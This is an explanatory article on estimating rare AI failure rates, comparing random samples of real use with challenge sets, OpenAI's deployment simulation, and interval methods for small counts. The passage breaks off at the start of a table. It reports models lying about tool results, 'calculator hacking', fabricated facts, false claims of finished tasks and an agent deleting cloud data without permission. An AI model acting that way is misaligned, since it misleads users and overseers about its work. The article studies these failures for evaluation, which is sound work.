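# Measuring rare AI failures with random samples of real use and with challenge sets

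## What the two kinds of test set measure

A safety evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI system a set of cases, such as messages from users, and counts the unacceptable answers. Developers run these tests before they release a model and publish the results, and regulators have begun to rely on them. An evaluator who wants to know how often a failure happens in real use draws cases at random from that use, while one who wants to know under what conditions the system fails writes or collects cases that are likely to provoke the failure. For the same system and failure, the two methods can give rates thousands of times apart even when both are carried out correctly.

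### Testing for confidence and testing for failures

Software engineers drew this distinction decades before today's AI assistants existed. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) separated tests meant to find failures from tests meant to give confidence in a program's daily performance. Unusual inputs help testers find failures, but only tests that imitate typical use can show how well the program will perform in daily use. Hamlet and Taylor expected the two kinds of test to have little in common.

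Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, called the two activities debug testing and operational testing. The debug tester probes for failures so that programmers can fix their causes. The operational tester runs the program on the mix of inputs it will meet in service and waits for failures. Debug testing may uncover many failures that almost never occur in operation, and fixing them hardly improves the program. Operational testing tends to find the most frequent failures early, but it has little chance of finding the very rare ones. Frankl and colleagues judged a bug's importance only by how often it makes the program fail. That measure suits few safety questions, since a very rare failure may do the most harm.

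Researchers in language technology also use both kinds of test set. Most of their benchmarks come from collections of existing text, so they contain few examples of rare constructions. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) contrasts these benchmarks with challenge sets, also called test suites, which researchers had long used to evaluate machine translation and had recently taken up again after a gap of about two decades. The builders of challenge sets wanted systematic coverage and control over the data, and they accepted that the sets would not resemble ordinary text.

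Developers of AI models now often pursue both aims with one collection of prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the usual pre-release evaluation as a mix of prompts chosen for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Such evaluations serve "two intertwined goals": to see how a model responds in situations that hardly ever arise, and to learn which misbehaviors will occur after release and how often. Choosing prompts this way helps with the first goal but makes the second harder to achieve.

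### The terms

Frankl and colleagues define a *failure* as an output that a program's specification does not allow for the given input. An AI assistant's specification is usually a written policy, and a *grader*, who may be a person or another model, decides whether an answer violates it. Frankl and colleagues also assumed that a program always gives the same output for the same input and that testers notice every failure. Neither assumption holds for a language model, because it can answer the same prompt harmfully once and harmlessly the next time, and graders make mistakes.

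A *case* is the unit the evaluator counts, such as a whole conversation, a single reply or a task the system carries out. Williams and colleagues count replies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026), which deals with online platforms, defines prevalence as the fraction of all user views on a given day that went to content violating a policy. A forbidden video with a million views therefore counts a million times as much as one viewed once. The choice of unit changes the measured failure rate. If conversations average five replies and each bad conversation contains one bad reply, 7 failures per 100,000 conversations is the same as 1.4 per 100,000 replies.

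A *random-prevalence sample* is a set of cases drawn at random from real or expected use, so each kind of case appears in the sample about as often as it does in that use. Evaluators use the sample to estimate the *natural rate*, the share of cases in real use that contain the failure. Natural rates are usually so small that they are easier to read as failures per 100,000 cases than as percentages.

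A *challenge set* consists of cases written or selected because they are likely to make the system fail. A *challenge stratum* is a defined group of cases within the set that has its own result, such as the cases on one topic or the cases that use one tactic for getting around a refusal. The *challenge failure rate* is the share of cases in a stratum on which the system fails. A challenge set with no subdivisions is a single stratum.

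### An invented assistant

An imaginary assistant has 1,000,000 conversations in a month, and the failure occurs in 70 of them. Most of these 70 are among the few conversations on a sensitive subject. We assume for now that the grader never makes mistakes.

| Kind of conversation | Conversations | Share of use | Failures | Failure rate | Contribution to the natural rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
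| On the sensitive subject | 10,000 | 1% | 50 | 0.5% (500 per 100,000) | 5 per 100,000 |
| All others | 990,000 | 99% | 20 | about 2 per 100,000 | 2 per 100,000 |
| All conversations | 1,000,000 | 100% | 70 | 7 per 100,000 | 7 per 100,000 |

The assistant's developer also has a challenge set of 400 prompts. The assistant fails on 80 of them, a challenge failure rate of 20%.

The natural rate is 7 per 100,000, or 0.007%, so the challenge figure is nearly 2,900 times as high. Both are correct. The natural rate measures how often the assistant failed in that month's conversations, while the 20% measures how often it failed on these 400 prompts. Applying the 20% to the month's traffic would predict 200,000 failures, when there were 70. It would be just as wrong to apply the natural rate to the challenge prompts, which would predict 0.03 failures, when there were 80. A developer who knew only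 the natural rate could easily believe that the assistant resists deliberate provocation, even though one in five of these prompts makes it fail.

Real systems show gaps of the same order. In data from Williams and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content in 13.7 of every 100,000 replies to ChatGPT users and on 16.9% of the challenging prompts for that category.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists four things besides the model that affect a measured rate of harm: the procedure for eliciting the harm, the rule for scoring answers, the threat model (the assumptions about who might cause harm and how) and the sampling method. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. A claim that the assistant fails 20% of the time is therefore incomplete without a description of the cases tested.

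### Shares of use and failure rates

One equation connects the two kinds of measurement. Divide all use into kinds of case that do not overlap and that together leave nothing out. Write *w* for a kind's share of use and *f* for the system's failure rate on that kind. Then

natural rate = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

In words, the natural rate is the sum, over all kinds of case, of each kind's share of use times its failure rate. This is an instance of what probability theory calls the law of total probability. For the invented assistant there are two terms:

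0.01 × 0.005 + 0.99 × 0.0000202 = 0.00005 + 0.00002 = 0.00007

which is 7 per 100,000. The sensitive conversations make up 1% of use and contribute five sevenths of the failures.

Inputs can be divided into kinds as finely as one likes, until every possible input is its own kind. For a program that always responds to an input in the same way, each *f* is then 0 or 1, and the sum is the total probability of meeting an input on which the program fails. Frankl and colleagues define the failure probability this way and call the list of all the *w*'s, one for each input, the operational profile. For a language model, the *f* of a single prompt can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because the model's answers vary.

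Hamlet, Mason and Woit applied the same sum to software components in *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components*. They wrote it for reliability, the probability that a component does not fail, so each share multiplies a success rate, 1 − *f*. The maker of a component cannot know how customers will use it, so Hamlet and colleagues proposed that the maker measure the failure rate for each kind of input and publish the rates on a data sheet. A customer who knows the share of each kind of input in their application can then calculate the component's reliability there.

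The separation matters for AI systems too, because the share of sensitive conversations can change while the model does not. Suppose a news event doubles the number of sensitive conversations to 20,000 out of 1,000,000 in a month, and both failure rates stay the same. The natural rate rises from 7 to about 12 per 100,000. An evaluator who tracked only the total might conclude that the model had become worse, when the rise came from a change in what users were asking.

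An evaluator can use a random-prevalence sample to estimate the whole sum without knowing any of its terms. The sample also includes kinds of case that nobody has thought of, in proportion to their share of use. With a challenge set, an evaluator can estimate some of the *f*'s but none of the *w*'s, because the 400 prompts contain no information about how often users write anything like them.

The failure rate on a challenge set may also be the wrong *f* for a kind of input. In the scheme of Hamlet and colleagues, the maker tests each kind with inputs drawn at random from it, but people who build challenge sets usually look for hard inputs. Even if all 400 prompts concerned the sensitive subject, their 20% failure rate would be 40 times the assistant's 0.5% rate in real conversations on that subject. The 20% would be the *f* of a narrower kind, sensitive conversations as difficult as those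 in the challenge set, and we wouldn't know what share of use belongs to that kind.

### Why neither set can do the other's work

Suppose the developer draws 10,000 of the month's conversations at random and reads them all. The expected number of failures is 10,000 × 0.00007 = 0.7. The probability of finding none is 0.99993 to the power of 10,000, or just under one half. The probability of finding exactly one is 35%, which gives an estimate of 10 per 100,000, and the probability of finding two or more is 16%, which gives at least 20 per 100,000. The true rate is 7 per 100,000, but a sample of this size cannot produce an estimate between 0 and 10 per 100,000.

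The random sample is even less useful for studying what causes failures. About 100 of the 10,000 conversations would be on the sensitive subject, and the expected number of failures among them is 0.5. The developer would probably find one failure or none, too few to tell which wording or situation triggers the failure, or whether a new version of the assistant is better.

Rarer failures are harder to find by random sampling. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) gives a rule of thumb for automated agents that a tester who samples at random needs at least 1/ε trials to be confident that a failure rate is below some value ε. The paper instead searched for failures adversarially, using a learned predictor of where they would occur. In two experiments, this search found failures with 198 and 3,100 times fewer trials than random testing. Larger random samples of AI conversations have the same limit.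 OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method in which an unreleased model answers a large random sample of past conversations, and notes that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a run of a million. OpenAI recommends the method for the range of risks that arise in ordinary use, and reserves targeted evaluations for rare, severe risks.

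The challenge set produces 80 failures, which are enough to sort and compare, and the developer can run the same prompts on the next version. But the 20% failure rate depends on the mix of cases its makers chose. Dropping 200 prompts that the assistant handled correctly would raise the rate to 40%, while adding 400 easy prompts on which it never fails to the original set would lower it to 10%. Neither change affects the assistant's natural rate, which is still 7 per 100,000. Frankl and colleagues write that when testers select cases in any way other than by sampling from the operational profile, the chance of hitting a failure bears "no necessary relation" to the failure probability in use.

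Developers sometimes give this warning themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, presents results on conversations that the company chose because its existing models did not yet handle them well, and states that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. Another of its tests uses prompts that attacker models wrote to get past the refusals of earlier GPT models. Two older models refused these prompts less often than Astra did, which OpenAI calls expected given the prompts' purpose.

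A challenge set also covers only what its makers thought of. Of the 70 failures that users of the invented assistant met, 20 happened in conversations unrelated to the sensitive subject. A team that wrote prompts only about that subject would miss the conditions behind those 20, however many prompts it wrote. OpenAI therefore uses several methods, according to its overview of how it measures alignment (whether models behave as intended). It uses fixed test sets for failures it already knows, observation of real use for a wider range of tasks, and AI agents that search for failures too rare or too consequential to wait for. When the agents find a failure that the fixed tests do not cover, the company checks it and builds a new test set around it.

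## Drawing a sample that reflects real use

To estimate a natural rate, an evaluator has to decide what counts as one case, which traffic to draw cases from, how to draw them and over what period. Each decision changes the result, sometimes by more than the difference between two models. If the model is already in use, the evaluator can grade the sampled conversations directly. An unreleased model has no real conversations to sample, so the evaluator has to predict its rates.

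### What to count

We can also measure the invented assistant's failure rate per user, as well as per conversation and per reply. Suppose its 1,000,000 conversations, with five replies each on average, came from 250,000 users. Some users had more than one bad conversation, so the 70 failures affected only 50 people, or 1 in 5,000 users.

| Unit | Number in the month | Number with a failure | Rate per 100,000 |
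|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 5,000,000 | 70 | 1.4 |
| Conversation | 1,000,000 | 70 | 7 |
| User | 250,000 | 50 | 20 |

These rates all describe the same month, but one can rise while another falls. Suppose traffic stays the same the next month and 90 replies are bad, but all 90 go to just 25 users. The rate per reply rises from 1.4 to 1.8 per 100,000, while the rate per user falls from 20 to 10. A team trying to improve the model would track the rate per reply, because the model can fail on any reply. A regulator who wants to know how many people encountered the failure needs the rate per user. That rate needs to be reported with its time period, because people have more chances to encounter a failure in a month than in a week.

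Published figures show gaps of a similar size. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency involving psychosis or mania. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the estimates are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These figures count signs of distress, not model failures, but the choice of unit affects both in the same way. The post's figures on suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, are harder to compare because they also differ in what they count. The user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

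For an agent, which carries out a task by calling tools such as a web browser or a command line, the natural unit is often the task. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 simulated coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 34 of Astra's tasks (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). A single agent task can involve hundreds of tool calls, so a rate per call would be far lower for both models. The comparison between them might also change if one model makes more calls per task.

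### The sampling frame

A *sampling frame* is the list or stream of cases the evaluator draws from, after all exclusions. A sample can represent only the cases in its frame. Williams and colleagues drew from ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions of the GPT-5 models, and only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, OpenAI's own employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, developer traffic through OpenAI's programming interface, and Codex, the company's coding agent. For technical reasons, they also excluded every conversation with an attached file. They write that their rates best represent this filtered subset of use.

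Excluding some traffic does little harm if the system fails about as often there as in the rest, but that is hard to know. Suppose the invented assistant has a private mode that its developer never samples. This mode accounts for 100,000 of the month's conversations but 30 of the 70 failures, because people prefer it for sensitive subjects. The frame then holds 900,000 conversations with 40 failures, a rate of 4.4 per 100,000 instead of 7. A larger sample doesn't help, because reading all 900,000 conversations would still give 4.4.

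Private mode accounts for 10% of use, but its failure rate is unknown. The developer can still calculate how much it might affect the natural rate, which is the average of the failure rates weighted by share of use. If private conversations failed at ten times the rate of the others, the natural rate would be 0.9 × 4.4 + 0.1 × 44, or about 8.4 per 100,000. Reporting the share of traffic outside the sampling frame lets readers make this calculation with their own assumptions.

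Samples of agent tasks have to exclude more cases, because an evaluator often has to reconstruct the files and programs the agent was working with. OpenAI's sampling frame for the Astra comparison included only its own employees' tasks, and only those where the agent had called at least one tool and the conversation and workspace could be recovered. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about risk inside the company, since outside customers use the agent differently.

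### Drawing the cases

In a uniform sample, every case in the frame has the same chance of being selected, called its *inclusion probability*. For a sample of 10,000 conversations from 1,000,000, this probability is 1%. Conversations that users complained about are not a uniform sample, nor are the first 10,000 conversations of a Monday morning.

The evaluator should sample the same unit that the rate counts, so a rate per reply calls for a sample of replies. If the evaluator instead samples conversations at random and then picks one reply from each, a reply in a one-reply conversation is ten times as likely to be chosen as a reply in a ten-reply conversation. The estimate will then be too low if failures tend to happen late in long conversations. Williams and colleagues avoided this by sampling uniformly from all eligible user messages, so a conversation with ten of them had ten chances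 to be included.

Cases from the same user or conversation tend to fail together. A person who gets a harmful reply may ask for more of the same the next day. When the evaluator draws replies one at a time from the whole month, this does not make the estimate for that month less precise, because 70 of the 5,000,000 replies are bad however they are spread among users. Precision suffers when the evaluator draws whole users and grades everything they received. The variance of the estimate then grows by a factor of roughly

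1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of cases per user and *ρ* is the correlation between two cases from the same user. With four conversations per user and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9. A sample of 10,000 conversations is then only as informative as about 5,300 conversations drawn singly.

Dependence between cases also affects predictions. If one persistent user accounts for 20 of the 70 failures, the natural rate falls from 7 to about 5 per 100,000 once that person leaves, even though the assistant hasn't changed. An evaluator who treats the 70 failures as independent events will be too confident in predicting next month's rate. One remedy is to recalculate the rate many times, each time on a random selection of users, including all of each user's cases, and report how much it varies. Williams and colleagues treat every sampled reply as an independent trial in their error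 bars and tests, which is a simplification when one user supplies several replies.

### The time window

Because the mix of requests shifts over time, a failure rate describes the period in which the evaluator measured it. A long window covers more of this variation, while a short, recent one is closer to the requests a new model will receive. Williams and colleagues based their predictions on conversations from long windows. For GPT-5.4, they used conversations that users had with GPT-5.2 between December 11, 2025 and January 31, 2026. The period they used to check the predictions began on March 12, when the newest of these conversations was almost six weeks old.

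They later concluded that recent data might have been the better choice. In the typical category of failure, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than it did between models. The opposite was true only in the categories with the largest variation. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI also adjusted its models' standing instructions during these periods, which may have caused some of the weekly variation.

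### Simulating a deployment

*Deployment simulation* is OpenAI's name for predicting a new model's natural failure rates from past conversations. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. The developer draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discards the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
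3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and freezes the grader's instructions for each one. The share of replies that the grader marks as failures is the predicted natural rate.
5. After release, the same graders assess real conversations with the new model. The developer checks whether the list missed an important kind of failure, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predictions were.

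The freeze in the fourth step keeps the scoring rule the same before and after release. Changing other parts of the procedure can also spoil the check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company could not fairly validate its predictions for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation in the meantime.

The simulation covers only one reply. Later messages in the original conversation responded to the old model, so the developer cannot reuse them. The method therefore misses failures that develop as a user and the new model respond to each other. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. Sample size also limits the method, and OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

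### How accurate the predictions were

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking was the grader.

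The team made the predictions for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before OpenAI released the model. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a final set on April 20, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the following day, so the outcomes could not have influenced either set of GPT-5.4 predictions.

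Across 60 pairs of category and model, predicted and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, an error of that size would give a prediction of 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks because the categories differ so much in frequency. For GPT-5.4, the observed rates ran from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 replies, so anyone who knew which failures were common would have achieved a high correlation. A harder test is whether the simulation predicts better than assuming that every rate stays the same as with the previous model. Williams and colleagues scored both sets of predictions by the probability each gave to the observed number of failures. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its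 average score was slightly worse, so the study gives no evidence that it predicts better overall than assuming no change.

Some of the results behind that average, in failures per 100,000 replies, were:

| Category | Observed with GPT-5.2 | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
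| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would become about three times as common. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they increased. The fabricated-facts category had a large effect on the overall result. On the predictions registered in April, the simulation scored slightly better than the assumption of no change, a margin that chance would produce about one time in five. The team then discovered that it had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. With the correct rate, the simulation scored slightly worse than the assumption of no change.

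Williams and colleagues emphasize the categories in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between the two models. The simulation was closer than the assumption of no change in 8 of these 11 categories, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, this grouping depends on the outcome, which a developer cannot know in advance. By definition, the assumption of no change was wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and nearly right in the second. The simulation's record on the direction of changes is better evidence that it detects real ones. Across the releases studied, it correctly predicted a rise or fall in 84% of cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

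The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as though it had run a search. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new kind of misalignment the team knows of in ChatGPT traffic from the period. An audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have revealed it before release, even though the replayed conversations came from an older model that didn't do this. This is the study's best evidence that the method can find failures nobody was looking for, but it is only one case, and the failure was fairly common.

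The simulation was better at finding the behavior than at predicting its rate. For GPT-5.4 it predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer who trusted the prediction would have thought the problem was nearly solved, when its rate had tripled since GPT-5.2. OpenAI acknowledges that such errors also make correct predictions less trustworthy, because any large predicted change could be an artifact of the simulation.

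### Where the errors came from

A prediction can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because users of the new model send different messages from those in the sample. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with an additional simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. Write *P* for the original prediction, based on GPT-5.2's conversations, *S* for the rate in the additional simulation and *R* for GPT-5.4's real rate. Then

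*P*/*R* = (*P*/*S*) × (*S*/*R*)

*S* and *R* come from the same model and traffic, so a gap between them must be due to the simulated environment, or to chance if there are few failures. *P* and *S* come from the same model and environment, so a gap between them reflects the change in traffic.

The errors can cancel each other out. Suppose the real rate is 10 per 100,000, but the environment hides half of the failures, so *S* is 5. If the older conversations provoke the failure twice as often as the newer ones, *P* is 10, which matches the real rate. An evaluator who compared only *P* with *R* would miss both errors.

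In the GPT-5.4 data, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the real product's, which they have since corrected.

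OpenAI considers this good news because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. A developer can also measure the environment's error before a release, by simulating the current model on its own conversations and comparing the simulated rates with the known real ones. The finding about traffic is harder to generalize, because a new feature may attract requests that no past conversation contains. Successive GPT-5 models offered users similar features, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

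### Simulating an agent's tools

The environment is hardest to reproduce for agents. A coding agent reads files, runs programs and sends requests over a network, and the files and web pages may have changed by the time of the simulation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would not be a solution, because the model could cause the harm that the developer is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original conversation, including the real tool responses, and a copy of the code as it stood at the time. The simulator could run commands in that copy, search a database of past tool calls and their responses, and read from network services without changing anything.

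OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that its employees had given to GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the candidate. To measure realism, it showed another model one real and one simulated continuation of a task and asked it to pick the real one. Random guessing would pick the simulated one 50% of the time. The model picked it 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of this extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks, it misbehaved at rates close to the real ones, and OpenAI describes the differences as just about within the margin of error.

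A simulation can look realistic and still give an inaccurate rate. The original tool responses are less helpful when the new model acts differently from the old one, which may be when new kinds of misbehavior appear. Realism also has to be measured again for each model. In OpenAI's later test of GPT-6 Astra, the judge chose the simulated version 42.6% of the time, so it could tell the two apart somewhat better than chance.

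### Public conversations as a substitute

Evaluators outside the AI companies rarely have access to private conversations. The closest public substitute that OpenAI has tested is WildChat, a collection of 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its makers offered free use of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their anonymized chats published. A uniform sample of WildChat therefore represents those volunteers at that time. People may avoid sensitive subjects when they know their chats will be public, and the use of AI has changed a great deal since then.

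Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the final reply. The rates predicted from these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data. The 1.75 is a mean, so large errors affect it more than they affect OpenAI's median of 1.5. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. They can distinguish a common failure from a rare one, but are a poor guide to modest differences between models.

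Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the analysis with 19 categories and five models, adding GPT-5 and the older model o3, which is partly why their figures differ from those in the paper. 95% of their WildChat predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. They also found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations about as often as it had in real use, although the conversations were more than a year older than the behavior.

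Outside evaluators also usually cannot see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Graders use this text to judge, for example, whether a model knew that a statement was false. When the grader could not see it, the average error for misaligned behavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1 in the three-model analysis by Williams and colleagues, an increase that may be due to chance. In the five-model analysis by Sheahan and Carroll, it rose from 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled.

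WildChat works worst for agent-related failures. In six such categories, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger than in the remaining categories. That number is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.6, since the six make up most of the eight categories of misaligned behavior. The two figures must come from different ways of averaging, and a few extreme errors probably account for much of the 37-fold difference. The weakness is unsurprising, because WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

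Sheahan and Carroll also ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four AI companies and ranked the models by how often a grader found any misaligned behavior. They could not check the other companies' results against real use, because those conversations are private too. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than others, since its users were talking to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues have asked other developers to run the comparison on their own data.

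## How large the random sample must be

How large a random sample must be depends on how rare the failure is and what the evaluator wants to learn. Showing that a failure is rarer than some limit takes the fewest cases. Estimating its rate takes more, and comparing the rates of two models can take even more. The calculations below assume that cases are independent and that the grader makes no mistakes.

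### When the sample contains no failures

Suppose a share *p* of all cases contain the failure. One random case is free of it with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability that *n* independent cases are all free of it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For 10,000 of the invented assistant's conversations, this gives the chance of just under one half found earlier, so finding no failures in a sample of that size is weak evidence of safety. To see which rates it does count against, the evaluator looks for the *p* at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

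(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*: if *n* random cases contain no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. For 10,000 conversations with no failures, the bound is 30 per 100,000, more than four times the assistant's true rate of 7. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such samples would contain no failures. It is not the probability that this assistant's rate is below the bound.

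Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the data were still compatible with a risk of 0.4% or even 12%. The rule is a good approximation even for small samples. With 20 patients it gives an upper bound of 15%, while the exact bound is 14%.

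An evaluator can use the same equation to find how many cases give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, which is about 3/*p*. The assistant's rate of 7 per 100,000 requires about 43,000 conversations. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations requires about 30 million, or all of the assistant's traffic for two and a half years. Sheahan and Carroll used this reasoning to describe the limits of their 100,000 WildChat conversations. A single failure in that sample corresponds to a rate of 1 per 100,000, but the true rate must be about 3 per 100,000 to give a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

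An upper bound is a poor substitute for an estimate because it can be much higher than the true rate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance on medicines recommends the rule of three for classifying the frequency of some side effects that did not appear in trials and were found only after the drug went on sale. This can make a side effect look more common than it is. The same mistake could be more dangerous for an AI developer, because it could hide an increase in failures. Suppose the first version of an assistant fails in 7 of every 100,000 conversations, but a sample of 10,000 contains no failures, and the developer records the upper bound of 30 per 100,000 as the failure rate. A second version that fails at 20 per 100,000 would look like an improvement, although the true rate has almost tripled.

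*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a real case in which a seemingly cautious false-positive rate made a disorder look less likely. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the upper bound of 3/13,000 as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while the authors' best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%.

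### Intervals for small counts

When a sample does contain failures, the evaluator can report a confidence interval, a range of rates compatible with the data. The usual formula relies on the normal approximation, which treats the estimate as if it followed a bell curve:

*p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

Here *p̂* is the observed failure rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends intervals of this type for language-model evaluations, and they work well when a test has many questions and the model gets many right and many wrong. They are unreliable for rare failures. If the sample contains no failures, the interval has zero width, implying certainty that the rate is zero. One failure in 10,000 conversations gives an interval from −10 to 30 per 100,000, even though a rate cannot be negative. Because about half of all samples of 10,000 from the invented assistant contain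 no failures, the supposed 95% interval would include the true rate only about half the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against the approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations, 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. They drew the true accuracies evenly from 0 to 100%, so few of their simulated models failed as rarely as the invented assistant. For rare failures, the number of failures matters more than the number of cases. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, discuss one rule of thumb that requires at least 5 or 10 expected failures, which for the assistant means 71,000 or 143,000 conversations.

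The *Clopper-Pearson interval*, also called the exact interval, calculates probabilities directly from the binomial distribution instead of approximating them with a bell curve. Its lower end is the failure rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many failures as were observed. Its upper end is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing at most that many. For one failure in 10,000 conversations, the interval runs from 0.25 to 56 per 100,000. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but they are often wider than necessary. McGrath and Burke calculated that estimating a rare rate to within 40% of its value takes about 40% more cases with this interval than with the other common ones.

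*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the exact interval to a model's chance of answering one fixed prompt harmfully. If none of *n* sampled answers is harmful, the interval runs from zero to 1 − (*α*/2)^(1/*n*), where *α* is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The upper end is then about 3.7/*n*, or 37 per 100,000 for 10,000 answers. This is higher than the 30 per 100,000 given by the rule of three, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end, rather than 5%. Evaluators should therefore state whether a bound is one-sided or two-sided.

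The *Jeffreys interval* comes from Bayesian statistics, in which the evaluator starts with a probability distribution over possible rates, called a prior, and updates it with the data. The Jeffreys prior has the same effect as adding half a failure and half a success to the sample. After *x* failures in *n* cases, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters *x* + ½ and *n* − *x* + ½, and the interval is its middle 95%. For one failure in 10,000 conversations, it runs from 1.1 to 47 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues used the same prior to keep their predictions above zero, because their scoring method would have given a prediction of zero an infinite penalty if even one failure had occurred. With no failures in 100,000 replies, they would predict 0.5 per 100,000.

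The *Wilson interval* keeps the bell curve but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed rate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a small change that greatly improves the interval near 0 and 1. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely at the start. The following 95% intervals are two-sided and in failures per 100,000:

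| Method | 0 failures in 10,000 | 1 failure in 10,000 | 7 failures in 100,000 |
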